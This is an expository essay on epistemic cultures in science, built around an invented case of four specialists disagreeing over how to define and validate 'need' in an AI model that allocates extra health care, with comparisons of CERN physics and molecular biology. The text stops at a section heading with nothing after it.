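# Epistemic Cultures, Scientific Disagreement and the Joint Design of AI

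## Specialists who must build one system but judge evidence differently

People trained in different sciences learn different ways of making and checking knowledge, which the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina calls epistemic cultures. These differences usually do little harm, because physicists rarely have to approve anthropologists' work. They matter more when people from several fields build one artificial intelligence (AI) system together. They may agree on the system's purpose and still disagree about what evidence would show that they have achieved it.

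In an invented case, a regional health service looks after 40,000 adults with long-term illnesses. It can afford extra care for 500 of them, in the form of weekly phone calls from a nurse, home visits and help getting to appointments. The managers want a computer model to choose the 500 "by need", and they appoint a team of four to build it: a machine-learning engineer, a health economist, a psychologist and an ethnographer (a researcher who studies people's lives through long conversations and often by spending time among them). Nobody on the team objects to the phrase "by need".

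The four disagree about what would prove that the finished model works. The engineer would withhold some patients' records from training, have the model predict how those patients fared, and measure how far off it was. The economist wants cost-effectiveness, meaning the additional healthy life that the service gets for its money when the model fills the places, compared with what the same money would have bought elsewhere. The psychologist would start with a validated scale, a questionnaire shown to measure need, against which anyone could then check the model's choices. The ethnographer would talk to both the patients the model picked and those it passed over, and would trust the model once its choices made sense given what they said about their lives. A model could meet any one of these standards and fail the other three. For example, a model that forecasts hospital bills very accurately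 might fill the programme with people whom a weekly phone call doesn't help.

### From a word to a column of data

Social scientists call need a construct, a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from measurements. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) starts with an easier example, a person's height. A ruler measures height well enough, though someone still has to decide whether shoes count and how to measure a person who uses a wheelchair. To conclude that one patient needs more than another, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence such as hospital admissions, prescriptions, answers to questions, or a cold flat.

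An operational definition specifies which measurement will stand for a construct. For example, a patient's need could be defined as the cost of her care over the next twelve months, or as her total score on a set of twelve questions.

The psychologist and the engineer take opposite approaches to such rules. The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) have the psychologist define the construct, write an explicit operational definition, and only then draft questions. The psychologist also has to decide whether need is one underlying condition or the sum of separate troubles, such as pain, debt and having nobody at home. If it is one condition that affects many answers, the answers should rise and fall together, and the questionnaire is a scale. If it is a sum of separate troubles, the answers need not correlate,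 so the questionnaire is an index and the usual statistics for internal consistency are irrelevant.

The engineer begins with whatever the database holds. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes this as making do. Data scientists seldom get data collected for their purpose, so they build a proxy for something like a patient's "healthcare need" from outcomes already recorded.

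That stand-in becomes the target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. For each of several thousand past patients, the engineer supplies a row of features (age, diagnoses, drugs, earlier admissions) and the value of the target, and the training procedure adjusts the model until it can predict the target from the features. The procedure never uses need itself. Terminology varies between papers, so it helps to check how each one defines "target variable". *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), for example, uses it for the quantity that the builders want and calls the recorded one the "label".

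How far a measurement captures the construct behind it is its construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach stress that this is a matter of degree, so no operational definition of need simply passes or fails. They divide it into seven aspects, several of which are easy to try on the cost of care:

- Cost looks plausible at first glance, since very sick people tend to run up bills. That is face validity, and it is weak evidence.
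- It does worse on content validity. What a patient costs depends on how ill she is and also on whether she can get to a doctor in the first place.
- If cost agreed with the psychologist's scale, and the scale was itself sound, that would be convergent validity.
- Suppose cost turned out to follow how readily a patient's family doctor refers people to specialists. The measurement would then be picking up something other than need, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

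They also count the consequences of using a measurement as part of its validity, which many engineers would treat as a separate matter. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), gives a similar list of six kinds of evidence and says that machine-learning practitioners are most familiar with one of them, whether a score predicts some external criterion.

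Accurate prediction does not make up for a poor choice of what to predict. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a problem that closely fits the team's task. Suppose the service ran a small programme of extra care last year, and the patients on it needed little hospital treatment, partly because of the programme. A model trained on their records correctly learns that patients like these need little hospital treatment, so it ranks them low for the care that helped keep them out of hospital. The model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome *Y* for a patient with features *X* under whatever care such patients happened to get. The service needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome if the patient gets no extra care. A model can estimate the first very well and still be badly wrong about the second, and testing it on unseen records will not reveal the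 error, because those records also reflect the effects of the extra care.

### How much proof is enough

A field's standard of evidence is the kind and amount of evidence it requires before accepting a claim. The four specialists differ on both.

The engineer's standard takes its form from the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI models. A benchmark for prediction has four parts, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*: a learning problem that states what to predict, a dataset split into a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public ranking of the models. The engineer could build a private version by setting aside 8,000 of the 40,000 records and computing, for each candidate model *f*,

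R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

This is the average penalty over the *n* patients set aside, where ℓ penalises the gap between the model's prediction *f*(*x*ᵢ) and the recorded value *y*ᵢ for each patient. If the engineer kept these patients out of the training, and they are independent draws from one population and numerous enough, the average is a good estimate of the model's error on further patients from that population. This guarantee is strong, and the other three specialists have nothing quite like it, but it concerns only the recorded target *y*ᵢ. Freiesleben and Zezulka require much more than a low error to conclude that the service should hand out places by this ranking. The learning problem has to describe the real task, and the rule that turns scores into decisions has to reflect what the outcomes are worth, be fair across subgroups and have no bad effects on the wider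 system.

The economist judges the programme by its cost per unit of health gained. Health economists measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, in which a year in full health counts as one and a year in poorer health as a fraction of one. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which appraises treatments for the public health service, prefers to get the fraction from the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire in which people rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Say the programme, with the model filling the places, costs £600,000 a year more than the present arrangement and yields 20 more QALYs. Each then costs £30,000, which is within NICE's current range of £25,000 to £35,000. That range applies only to NICE's technology appraisals, mostly of medicines, so the economist would be using it outside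 its intended scope. The calculation also doesn't require the 500 patients to be the neediest. A model that found the people whom a nurse can help at the lowest cost would do at least as well by this standard.

Stefana and colleagues set out the psychologist's standard in eighteen steps. The psychologist drafts three or four times as many questions as the final questionnaire will hold. Three to ten experts review them, and then five to fifteen people from the target population say whether the questions fit their experience. A large sample of patients fills in the survey, and a statistical technique called factor analysis shows which answers move together. The psychologist then tests the questionnaire's reliability (whether the same patient would get about the same score a few weeks later) and validity. Extensive planning alone usually takes up to a year. A health service that wants its model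 by the spring will find this delay hard to accept, but without these steps the psychologist will struggle to see what the model's predictions are worth.

The ethnographer's standard is much harder to quantify. Trundle, Gardner and Phillips (2024), in *The Ethnographic Interview*, argue that ethnographic interviews should not set out to confirm a hypothesis, because a hypothesis limits in advance the answers people can give. They also warn against questions that rest on a ready-made idea of what "care" is. The ethnographer could object to the psychologist's first step on the same grounds, because it rests on a ready-made idea of "need". *Just a knife wound this week, nothing too painful*, a study of people experiencing homelessness, shows the kind of material the team's ethnographer might bring back. Its lead researcher did fieldwork at a drop-in clinic, observing and talking with people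 there to learn how they saw their own health and what healthcare they felt they needed, without deciding beforehand which parts of their lives were relevant. By this standard, it is a success to find a concern that nobody had thought to ask about and that a questionnaire would therefore have missed.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, concede that nobody can say definitively when a measurement is valid enough, but hold that the standard should rise when the stakes are high. All four specialists would agree, given that sick people are waiting for the result, but each would probably ask for more of their own kind of evidence.

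### Three questions in one argument

Suppose the team tries an early version of the model on two patients. A man of 58 with heart failure, in and out of hospital all year, ranks near the top of the list. A woman of 81 who has not seen a doctor since her bus route closed ranks near the bottom. The ethnographer says she needs the extra care more than he does, and the engineer disagrees, based on the data. They are arguing about several things at once and might not notice.

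The argument is partly about whether "need" means how ill people are, how much they stand to gain from care, or something else. It is also about facts, such as whether the woman is ill and whether the nurse's calls would keep the man out of hospital. And it is partly about what ought to be done, since the service has 500 places and must decide whether to favour those who are worst off or those it can help most. Data can settle only the questions of fact. Another 10,000 patient records would improve the forecast of the man's admissions but would not help the team decide whom to favour.

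A crude way to find out what the engineer and the ethnographer are arguing about is to have them avoid the word "need" for ten minutes. If the disagreement disappears, it was about the word. But they may agree that the woman is probably sicker and that the man would gain more from the nurse, and still want to give the place to different people. In that case they disagree about what the service ought to do, and no measurement will settle that.

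Wallach and colleagues make a related distinction in the evaluation of AI systems, between conceptual debates about whether a definition reflects what people want it to reflect and operational debates about whether the instruments measured the defined concept properly. One reason they give for separating the two is that people without technical training can join a conceptual debate once the definition is written down. In the team's case, that would include patients, who can say a lot about what "need" should cover even if they can say very little about a loss function.

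These questions overlap, though. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses the words "torture" and "terrorism". What counts as torture may, at one level, be a verbal question that a philosopher can resolve by distinguishing senses of the word. But whether a community counts an act as torture greatly affects its attitude to the act, so what people ought to count as torture can be a serious practical question. The definition of "need" also has practical consequences in a service that allocates care by need, because it affects which patients get priority. Alexandrova and Fabian, writing on the measurement of wellbeing, argue that defining value-laden terms such as wellbeing or quality of care requires an evaluative standard, often a controversial one. Jacobs and Wallach argue that debates between rival understandings of fairness, another disputed construct, are debates about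 values. They think people should conduct them as such rather than in mathematics, which those most affected by the system can hardly follow.

The economist's figures are an example of how easily this happens. Patients report their own pain and mobility on the EQ-5D, but the weights that turn their answers into a fraction of a healthy year come from members of the general public, whom researchers ask to judge how good or bad various states of health would be. These judgements differ between countries, so the weights do too. NICE explains this openly, but by the time the fraction reaches the engineer's spreadsheet it looks like any other measurement, and a dispute about whether the public or the patients should set the weights is hard to see.

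### One target and one test

The team must settle these questions because it needs a target variable to train a model and a test to choose between candidate models. The engineer could combine cost, admissions and questionnaire scores into one target, but someone would have to set the weights, which would determine who gets a place. Building a separate model for each of the four specialists would only postpone the decision, since the team must eventually produce one list for the 500 places.

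Nothing in the software forces the team to agree before work continues. If the meeting runs out of time, the engineer may train the model on the existing database, which has complete data on costs and admissions, questionnaire scores for a few hundred patients and nothing on loneliness. Or the engineer may ask a large language model to write the code. Zhang and Coston note that some analysts may let the language model choose the prediction target and how to estimate it. Working code will contain a target even if nobody on the team chose it. Either way, the service ends up with an operational definition of need that none of the four argued for. That definition leaves out the ethnographer's interviews, which do not fit into any column of the database.

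## What an epistemic culture is

An epistemic culture, in Knorr Cetina's sense, is the set of practices, instruments, social arrangements and preferences by which a field produces and warrants knowledge. To warrant a claim is to give other people good reason to accept it. The concept covers both a field's standard of evidence and the surroundings that standard depends on. In an anthropology department, for example, the ethnographer's interviews would count as evidence. Colleagues there know how to read, question and build on such material, and they credit people who collect it well.

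Knorr Cetina's definition of an epistemic culture varied over the years. In her 1991 article *Epistemic Cultures*, she used the term for what the untidy everyday work of experimenting in one field adds up to. Her better-known 1999 book of the same title is about the arrangements that "make up how we know what we know" in a given field. It also has a shorter definition, "cultures that create and warrant knowledge", which Kruse and Silvast start from in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*. Sociologists had been watching scientists at work since the late 1970s, and had found much more interpretation and negotiation than textbooks describe. But they still assumed that all the sciences work in roughly the same way, and Knorr Cetina set out to show that the sciences differ in how they work.

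### Looking at one science from another

Anyone who spends a year in a laboratory will see thousands of small procedures, with no obvious way to tell which are important. In *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, Knorr Cetina dealt with this problem by comparing high energy physics, whose experimenters smash particles together to find out what matter is made of, with molecular biology, which studies the genes and proteins of living cells. Physicists' months of tests on a detector look like ordinary diligence until one has watched a biologist respond to a failed reaction by changing something and trying again. The comparison shows how the fields differ, but she didn't claim that it reveals the essence of either.

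The observations took more than a decade. From 1987 she attended and taped physicists' meetings at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The biologists worked in Heidelberg and Göttingen.

### Physicists who work on signs

In the 1980s CERN had two large experiments, UA1 and UA2, that studied collisions between protons and antiprotons. CERN approved them in 1978, and they ended in 1991. From 1987 to 1990 they collected data in only four periods of about four months each. Design, installation and testing took up most of the remaining time.

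Even during those months the physicists could observe particles only through the traces they left, because most of the particles they wanted are far too small to see and last for perhaps a billionth of a second. A particle passing through the detector, a machine several storeys high, knocks electrons loose or causes flashes of light. Computer programs assemble these signals into tracks and energies, and pick out, for example, the tracks that look like those of electrons. The physicists then use these reconstructed events to calculate quantities they can compare with a theory's predictions. This is why Knorr Cetina describes high energy physics as work on signs of objects rather than, as in most sciences, on the objects themselves.

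Most of the signs that physicists detect come from background, their word for other processes that leave traces like the ones they are looking for. In the search for the Z boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, they kept fewer than one event for every 10¹⁰ interactions. When UA2 later looked for the top quark, they expected about 40 top events among six million that had already passed a first test for electrons. At that stage, misjudging the background by one event in 100,000 would produce an error of 60 events, more than the whole expected signal.

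A measurement on its own therefore doesn't count as a result. Purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves", the physicists told her. One of her examples is the strong coupling constant, α_s, which determines how readily quarks give off gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. The experimenters look for collisions that produce a W boson, another carrier of the weak force. They count how many of these come with one jet (a narrow spray of particles) and how many with none, and take the ratio:

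R_exp = N(W + 1 jet) / N(W + 0 jets).

To get from this ratio to α_s, the physicists have to know what ratio each possible value of α_s would produce in their particular detector. They find out with a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that uses random draws to play out a large number of imaginary collisions. They put into it the relevant theory, the way quarks and gluons break up into jets, and a model of the detector. The output is a curve, R_sim(α_s), which rises as α_s rises. Their value for the constant is the one at which the curve meets the measured ratio:

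R_sim(α_s) = R_exp.

If they modelled the detector badly, the curve will be in the wrong place and their value for α_s will be wrong, even if they counted every collision correctly.

So the physicists spend more time designing and building their equipment and predicting how it will perform than on anything to do with data. Knorr Cetina calls this "the care of the self", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Michel Foucault, with the experiment as the self. The physicists call it "understanding" the detector, by which they mean knowing what comes out when a given physical process happens inside it. Part of that knowledge is a list of efficiencies, the fractions of real particles that survive each step of identification. She counted up to nine for a single particle. If there are nine independent steps and each catches 95 per cent of the particles that reach it, the experiment keeps 0.95⁹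 of them, or about 63 per cent, so a physicist who finds 63 particles should correct the number to about 100.

What an experiment failed to find, or might have got wrong, is also worth publishing. When the physicists didn't find the top quark, they could still state a mass below which it was unlikely to exist, because they would probably have detected a lighter one. Limits like this were perhaps the most common output of collider experiments. (Physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, found the top quark in 1995.) Published results also include long lists of possible errors. One of the physicists described a systematic error as "a way to measure our ignorance". The lists often grow with more data, because the physicists can replace a vague entry with several precise ones.

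The most surprising entry on these lists comes from disagreement among theories. To predict how often a collision will produce a certain kind of event, physicists need to know how densely quarks and gluons are packed inside the proton. They describe this with structure functions. In early 1991 about 45 sets of these functions were available, and they embodied different theories of how to extend a few low-energy measurements to higher energies. Nobody could say which was right. The physicists preferred to use all of them, leaving out only those that recent measurements had made obsolete. With each function *i* they calculated a cross-section σᵢ, which expresses how likely the process is, and they recorded the spread of the answers as a theoretical error:

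theoretical error ≈ spread of σ₁, σ₂, …, σ₄₅.

Knorr Cetina points out that this practice looks odd from other fields. When sociologists or molecular biologists have several theories of the same thing, they divide into camps and argue, and it doesn't occur to them to calculate how far wrong they might all be. The physicists' habit is admirable, but their estimate deserves some caution because all 45 functions started from much the same measurements. If those measurements were misleading, or if every theory shared a false assumption, the answers could lie close together and all be wrong.

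### Biologists who handle things

The molecular biologists worked directly with their objects every day. They grew cells, bred mice, dissolved tissue, froze it, spun it in centrifuges and ran it through columns. Knorr Cetina (1999), in *What Is a Laboratory?*, calls this a technology of intervention and contrasts it with the physicists' technology of representation. The biologists treated a specimen as material to process and did not expect it to behave as it would in nature.

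They relied heavily on trained hands and eyes. They learned from laboratory lore to do their experiments in person and to be wary of interpreting results from experiments they hadn't attended. If a method worked somewhere else, they preferred to travel there and watch rather than learn it from a written protocol. They doubted that anyone could solve a bench problem from a distance by thinking about it. An experienced researcher could draw on years of bench practice without being able to explain what she had learned, and didn't much care to try.

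The 1991 article describes a problem that both fields face and treat very differently. To find the length of DNA or RNA fragments, biologists use an electric voltage to pull them through a gel, then record them as bands on X-ray film. The bands are easiest to read in the middle of the film, so the biologist must switch off the voltage at the right moment to get them there. That moment depends on the length of the fragments, which she doesn't yet know. She could run several gels at once and stop each at a different time, but the biologists thought this too slow, because each extra gel needs its own reaction mix, each mix needs its own purified extract, and any of these can go wrong. They left the timing to each researcher's feel for it, built up from earlier runs and colleagues' stories.

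The physicists' version concerns the trigger, the system that decides which collisions to record. The detector takes in nothing new while the trigger is deciding. A less demanding trigger lets through more of the events the physicists want, but also more background than the computers and analysts can handle. The right setting depends on the mass of the top quark, which the physicists are trying to measure. They settled such trade-offs in meetings, calculated the losses from each choice, kept a record and included the losses in the analysis. The physicists therefore deal with the circularity as a group and on paper, whereas the other field relies on an experienced person.

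The two fields also respond differently when an experiment fails. Physicists investigate, and aren't satisfied until they have data showing what went wrong. Biologists vary the procedure, run it again and keep whatever works. If a reaction yields nothing, they might try a different temperature, then a fresh batch of enzyme. Knorr Cetina calls this "blind variation", after the mutations in evolution, which arise without regard to what the organism needs. The variations are blind in that biologists try them without first diagnosing the cause, though an experienced biologist is unlikely to choose them at random. Biologists may get a reaction to work without ever learning why it failed before.

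### Credit and cooperation

By the late 1990s, each of the four experiments at the collider CERN then ran had up to 500 physicists, and no individual could claim a result as her own. Gläser, Bielick and colleagues (2015), in *Research cultures as an explanatory factor*, went through the 1999 book passage by passage and identified what each field takes for granted. They point to the doctoral student at CERN, who defends a thesis alone at his home university and then appears in an alphabetical list of authors when "his" results are published.

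Conference talks worked in a similar way. In *How Superorganisms Change*, Knorr-Cetina describes a 1991 UA2 meeting where the organiser passed round a list of everyone who had given a talk in the past four years, so that the physicists could decide whose turn it was. The speaker didn't need to have worked on the topic. It mattered more whether she had already had a chance to speak and whether she needed the exposure to get a job. After a group had spent years developing one kind of equipment, the collaboration often chose another. The group's members could stay and work on the chosen design, because the collaboration needed their labour and money. The physicists had no enforceable contracts, and Knorr-Cetina thinks they kept their commitments to one another partly because they expected to meet again in the next experiment.

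Each molecular biologist had their own project, in a laboratory that people identified with its director. Laboratories raced to be first with a finding, and colleagues within a laboratory fought over whose name would come first on the paper. These conditions made cooperation hard, and researchers were reluctant to share information and materials with someone who had nothing to offer in return. Physicists also competed, but mainly for a place in one of the few experiments, and once they joined one they depended on everyone else's work.

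### What a borrowed method brings with it

Knorr Cetina explains why molecular biologists would doubt that they have something to learn from the physicists' habit of diagnosis. Biologists know so little about a living organism that they soon get stuck when they try to understand a failure. Their tools come largely from the same cellular machinery, so studying the tools runs into the same difficulty. Knowing the size of an error also helps only if one can subtract it. A physicist whose detector misses a third of the particles can correct the count, but a biologist whose plasmid (a ring of DNA that can carry a gene into a cell) produces the wrong protein has to build the plasmid again.

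The social arrangements reinforce these differences. When an experiment lasts twenty years and its members share the credit, some of them can spend a long time studying one component. A biologist on a short contract who needs a first-author paper can't easily spend a year finding out why something failed when a new variation might work next week.

Knorr Cetina concludes that biologists could work like physicists only by changing many things at once, in effect the whole epistemic culture. She doesn't say this is impossible, and her general claim is only that other components *often* sustain a central component and make it effective. She reached it by reasoning about how the parts of two working fields fit together. A field that had tried and failed to change one component alone would be better evidence, but the paper doesn't offer one. Her chapter on laboratories does describe a change that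 succeeded, and much of the astronomers' daily work changed with it. When astronomers replaced photographic plates with light-sensitive electronic chips, they could send one another their data, and people around the world could work on the same images at once, whatever the weather. With space telescopes, astronomy was turning from an observational science into one that processes images indoors.

Someone who wants to borrow a method should therefore find out what it depended on in its original setting. The health service team, for instance, could copy the physicists' treatment of the 45 structure functions. It could rank the patients by expected cost, then by expected benefit, then by questionnaire score, and see how many of the 500 places go to different patients. This would take little work and be well worth doing. But the physicists could treat their spread as an error because all 45 functions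 were used to calculate the same physical quantity, which had a right answer. The economist and the psychologist are measuring different things. If 200 places go to different patients, the team has learned how much depends on its choice of definition, and it would be a mistake to treat that difference as error around a true list.

Gläser and colleagues describe a joint project damaged by an unnoticed difference between fields. Its programmers had developed a computer model of how brains process information, working with neurobiologists who experimented on animals. After long training, the animals would repeat a simple task for hours, while the experimenters varied the stimuli according to a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The programmers then worked with psychologists, who studied people. Because people get bored, the psychologists used a different distribution, the bi-Gaussian, which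 their textbooks recommend. The model was built for a Gaussian one. Nobody noticed the mismatch until the experiment was over, and most of the data were unfit for publication. One sentence about the stimuli at the first meeting would have prevented this, but each field considered the point too ordinary to mention.

### Disciplines, paradigms, communities and thought styles

Several older terms overlap with this one, and an example for each shows where they come apart.

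A discipline is a unit of teaching and employment, with its own departments, degrees and journals. An experimenter at CERN and a theorist who works mostly alone may have the same degree and work for the same department, but on Knorr-Cetina's account they could easily belong to different epistemic cultures. She contrasts the communal life of the big experiments with the more solitary work of theoretical physics.

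Thomas Kuhn's paradigm, from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), is above all a model achievement from which a community of scientists learns which problems to work on and what a good solution looks like. Kuhn also used the word more broadly for everything such a community shares, a sense close to Knorr Cetina's concept. But if a collider result overthrew the accepted theory of particles, physicists would need a new paradigm, and they could still keep their epistemic culture by testing the new theory with the same huge collaborations, simulations and lists of errors.

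The political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of experts who share certain values and beliefs about causes and who want to influence policy. One of his cases was the scientists who pressed Mediterranean governments to control pollution of the sea. He allowed for members from several disciplines, so one community can draw on several epistemic cultures. The physicists at CERN work in much the same way as one another without needing to agree on any public policy.

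Ludwik Fleck, a physician and biologist, wrote in 1935 about the thought style that a group of researchers shares. Gläser and colleagues trace the idea of research cultures back to him. A thought style is mainly a trained readiness to see certain things. For example, a bacteriologist can see a bacterium in what looks like a blur to a beginner at the microscope. Fleck's term describes that difference well, but it fits UA2's list of past speakers less well. The list belongs to the physicists' epistemic culture because it helped to keep a large group working on one result, but it isn't a way of seeing.

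### How far two cases can carry the argument

Knorr Cetina compares only two fields, and one of them, high energy physics, is so unusual that almost any science would look different beside it. The comparison is still enough to show, as she claims, that experimental sciences don't all work in the same way. It can't show that every field has an epistemic culture, or how many such cultures there are. Her method is also better at finding differences than similarities, though the two fields do have some. Gläser and colleagues note, for example, that both the physicists and the biologists believe their objects exist independently of anyone's research. Her descriptions are also dated, since they cover work from the late 1980s and the 1990s. Many molecular biologists now spend their days analysing genetic data on a computer, which is closer to working on signs.

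Gläser and colleagues object that researchers often use "culture" to cover every difference between two fields, so the word explains none of them. They would limit it to basic assumptions that a group shares and takes for granted. Even then, the effects of culture are hard to isolate, because it usually influences a researcher in the same direction as her equipment, the objects she studies and her career. For example, a physicist may study her detector for years simply because nobody can look at a particle directly. An observer can tell what culture contributes only where these influences conflict, as in the project with the two kinds of stimuli. Gläser and colleagues conclude that explanations of what researchers do rarely need to include culture.

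This objection works against careless uses of the concept, such as simply blaming a failed collaboration on "cultural differences", but it is less damaging to Knorr Cetina's descriptions, because some of what she saw was a matter of preference. The biologists could have run several gels in parallel, though this would have had drawbacks. Sociologists could at least try to estimate how far apart their theories are. Knorr Cetina considers the obvious explanation for why they don't, that sociologists and biologists make few numerical predictions, and finds it insufficient. She doesn't test this judgement, but the objects physicists study don't seem to account for everything they do on their own.

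Talk of a field's culture can also hide disagreement inside the field. Gläser and colleagues mention that the sociologist Harry Collins found two "evidential cultures" among scientists trying to detect gravitational waves, which differed in how much empirical support they expected a claim to have. One group was entirely Italian and the other entirely American, so nobody can tell whether the difference was national. *Soziologische Wissenskulturen zwischen individualisierter Inspiration und prozeduraler Legitimation* (Keller and Poferl, 2017) compares qualitative sociology in Germany and France. As the title indicates, it contrasts the German reliance on procedure for legitimacy with the French reliance on the individual researcher's inspiration. Even analysts who share a field and a dataset can reach different conclusions. A colleague's job title is therefore only a rough guide to what she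 will accept as evidence, and it is better to ask her.

### Who knows what the experiment found

In her 1999 book, Knorr Cetina makes the bolder claim that in high energy physics the knower is the whole experiment, people and detector together. She writes of "the erasure of the individual as an epistemic subject", because no single physicist or small group produces the result. She credits the experiment with a sort of collective consciousness, which constant meetings and reports sustain. In molecular biology, she says, the knower is still a person.

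The philosopher Ronald Giere thinks this is unnecessary. His *Distributed Cognition in Epistemic Cultures* (2002) starts from a study of navigation on a US Navy ship. A sailor who judges the direction of a landmark by eye does well to get within five degrees. With an alidade, a sighting instrument, he can get within one. The sailor and the alidade together have an ability that the sailor alone lacks, but only the sailor knows where the landmark is. Similarly, hundreds of physicists and a detector can produce a result that no number of people could reach unaided, but only the physicists know it.

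Giere's argument also makes the two sciences look more alike. A biologist reading the bands on an X-ray film relies on equipment to learn something she could never learn by holding a sample of DNA. She and the film form a small system of the same general kind as CERN's large one. Knorr Cetina seems to have treated thinking as extending beyond one person's head only when it is spread over several people.

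Giere doesn't believe there is an objective fact about which way of talking is correct, and would choose whichever gives the best overall view of modern science. Vaesen, also a philosopher, objects from the other side that Giere's account still models distributed thinking on individual thinking. Whoever is right, physicists share authorship, talks and responsibility in a way that molecular biologists don't, and the concept of an epistemic culture depends only on that difference. But Giere's wording has a practical advantage. If a joint project produces a false result, people can explain what they did and correct it, and saying that only "the experiment" had known anything would be unhelpful.

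### Whether both ways are equally good

These descriptions don't show that the two fields' ways of working are equally good. In the 1991 article, Knorr Cetina mentions the question of which form of reasoning is more "progress-prone" but sets it aside. Later she observes that molecular biology had been very successful for twenty or thirty years. A field can evidently succeed with blind variation, but molecular biology might have done even better with more diagnosis. The biologists and the physicists can't be ranked by their successes, because they were trying to answer different questions.

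A fairer test would apply both methods to the same problem. Several laboratories struggling with the same reaction could agree that half will look for the cause while the others keep varying the procedure. They could then compare how long each group takes and how reliably the reaction works afterwards. Without such evidence, "we do it this way in my field" explains where a habit comes from, but the speaker still has to show that it suits the question at hand. This applies to all four members of the health service team.

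### Philosophers, social workers and software engineers

Knorr Cetina developed the concept in laboratories but looked beyond natural science from early on. Her chapter on laboratories includes experiments in social psychology, such as those in which students play a jury. These researchers try to make the situation resemble real life and to avoid influencing it, whereas molecular biologists interfere on purpose. She also compares the particle physicist to the psychoanalyst, since both work back from signs to hidden causes. Kruse and Silvast discuss studies of midwives, crime scene technicians and occupational health services. They also quote a later article by Knorr Cetina and Werner Reichmann on the factors that separate one group of specialists from another, including long training, a strong division of labour, distinctive tools, particular sources of money and the need to publish results.

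Philosophy meets some of these conditions. Philosophers train for years, publish their results and have firm views about what makes an argument good, but they need little equipment and mostly work alone or in small groups. Knorr Cetina wonders whether philosophers would treat the variation among their theories as a source of error, which implies that they have preferences of the kind she studies. A few treat this variation in a similar way when they spread their confidence over several moral theories. The concept of an epistemic culture can describe how philosophers justify claims and give credit for them. But her analysis of instruments and materials barely applies to philosophy, and without it the term means little more than a field's methods and manners.

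Social work poses a different difficulty, because much of its knowledge comes from home visits and is used to make decisions about families. Medicine was once in a similar position. Knorr Cetina describes how doctors in the eighteenth century examined patients at the bedside, in front of relatives who freely gave their opinions, and how the patient's account of the illness took priority. Once patients came to hospitals, the doctors' own territory, doctors consulted one another in Latin and relied more on what they could see and hear in the body. Social workers still work largely in their clients' own territory. They create and warrant knowledge through case notes, supervision and sometimes evidence in court, so the short definition covers them. But a description of their epistemic culture would have to give trust and feeling a larger place than Knorr Cetina gave them in her studies of laboratories.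 Kruse and Silvast make this point about professions in general. In one of their studies, midwives worked to make expectant parents *want* the knowledge the health service offered.

Software engineers are more like laboratory scientists. They work directly with programs all day, have specialised tools, and can see within minutes whether a change has worked. When a program fails, one engineer may trace the fault to its cause before changing anything, much as the physicists would. Another may change a setting, run the tests and move on once they pass. If both habits are common in the same office, "the epistemic culture of software engineering" is probably too broad a unit. An observer would do better to study a particular kind of team, such as one that writes control software for aircraft, and find out whether its tools, its rules for approving changes and its way of assigning blame support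 one another as the parts of a CERN experiment did. Newer groups such as AI safety researchers need the same kind of study, since a shared name and shared worries aren't enough to make an epistemic culture.

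## Kinds of disagreement and how each should be met

The ethnographer on the health service team says the 81-year-old woman whose bus route closed needs home visits, and the engineer says she doesn't. Whether they should collect more data, define a word, move closer to each other's view or take a vote depends on the kind of disagreement they are having. Philosophers distinguish genuine, merely apparent, merely verbal, faultless, peer and deep disagreements. *Supporting Pluralism by Artificial Intelligence* (Human, Bidabadi and Savenkov, 2018) turns these six types into a scheme for labelling disagreements on the web. The types overlap. For example, a deep disagreement is also genuine, and it may or may not be between peers.

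### Disagreements that disappear

Two people genuinely disagree about a question of fact if their beliefs about it can't both be true. Cohnitz and Marques (2013), in *Disagreements*, point out that people can argue fiercely even when their beliefs are compatible, and can disagree without communicating at all. The ethnographer may mean that the woman needs visits this month, while she recovers from a fall, and the engineer may mean that she won't need them for most of the coming year. In that case their disagreement is only apparent, and anyone can end it by asking how long the visits would last.

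Carrie Jenkins, whose definition Cohnitz and Marques quote, calls a dispute merely verbal if the parties are sincere, don't disagree about the subject matter, and only appear to because they use some piece of language differently. The usual example is William James's story of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. James's fellow campers had argued at length about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once James separated the two meanings, the campers had nothing left to disagree about.

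Avoiding the word "need" for ten minutes was a crude test for this. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* describes a more exact one, the subscript gambit, which replaces the disputed word with two new terms. "Needs₁ home visits" might mean that without them the woman will probably be in hospital within a year, and "needs₂ home visits" that she has no other way of seeing a nurse or doctor. The people disagreeing may find they agree that she needs₂ the visits but doesn't need₁ them, and also agree on what the service should do. If so, the dispute was merely verbal and they can drop it. Chalmers warns that the test can fail for very basic words. If a language had only one moral word, such as "good", people who gave it up would still have moral disagreements but couldn't state them.

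Chalmers also mentions merely verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. This is probably at least part of why the team accepted the phrase "by need" so easily. Such agreement can do more harm than a verbal dispute, because people seldom investigate when they agree.

### Words worth arguing over

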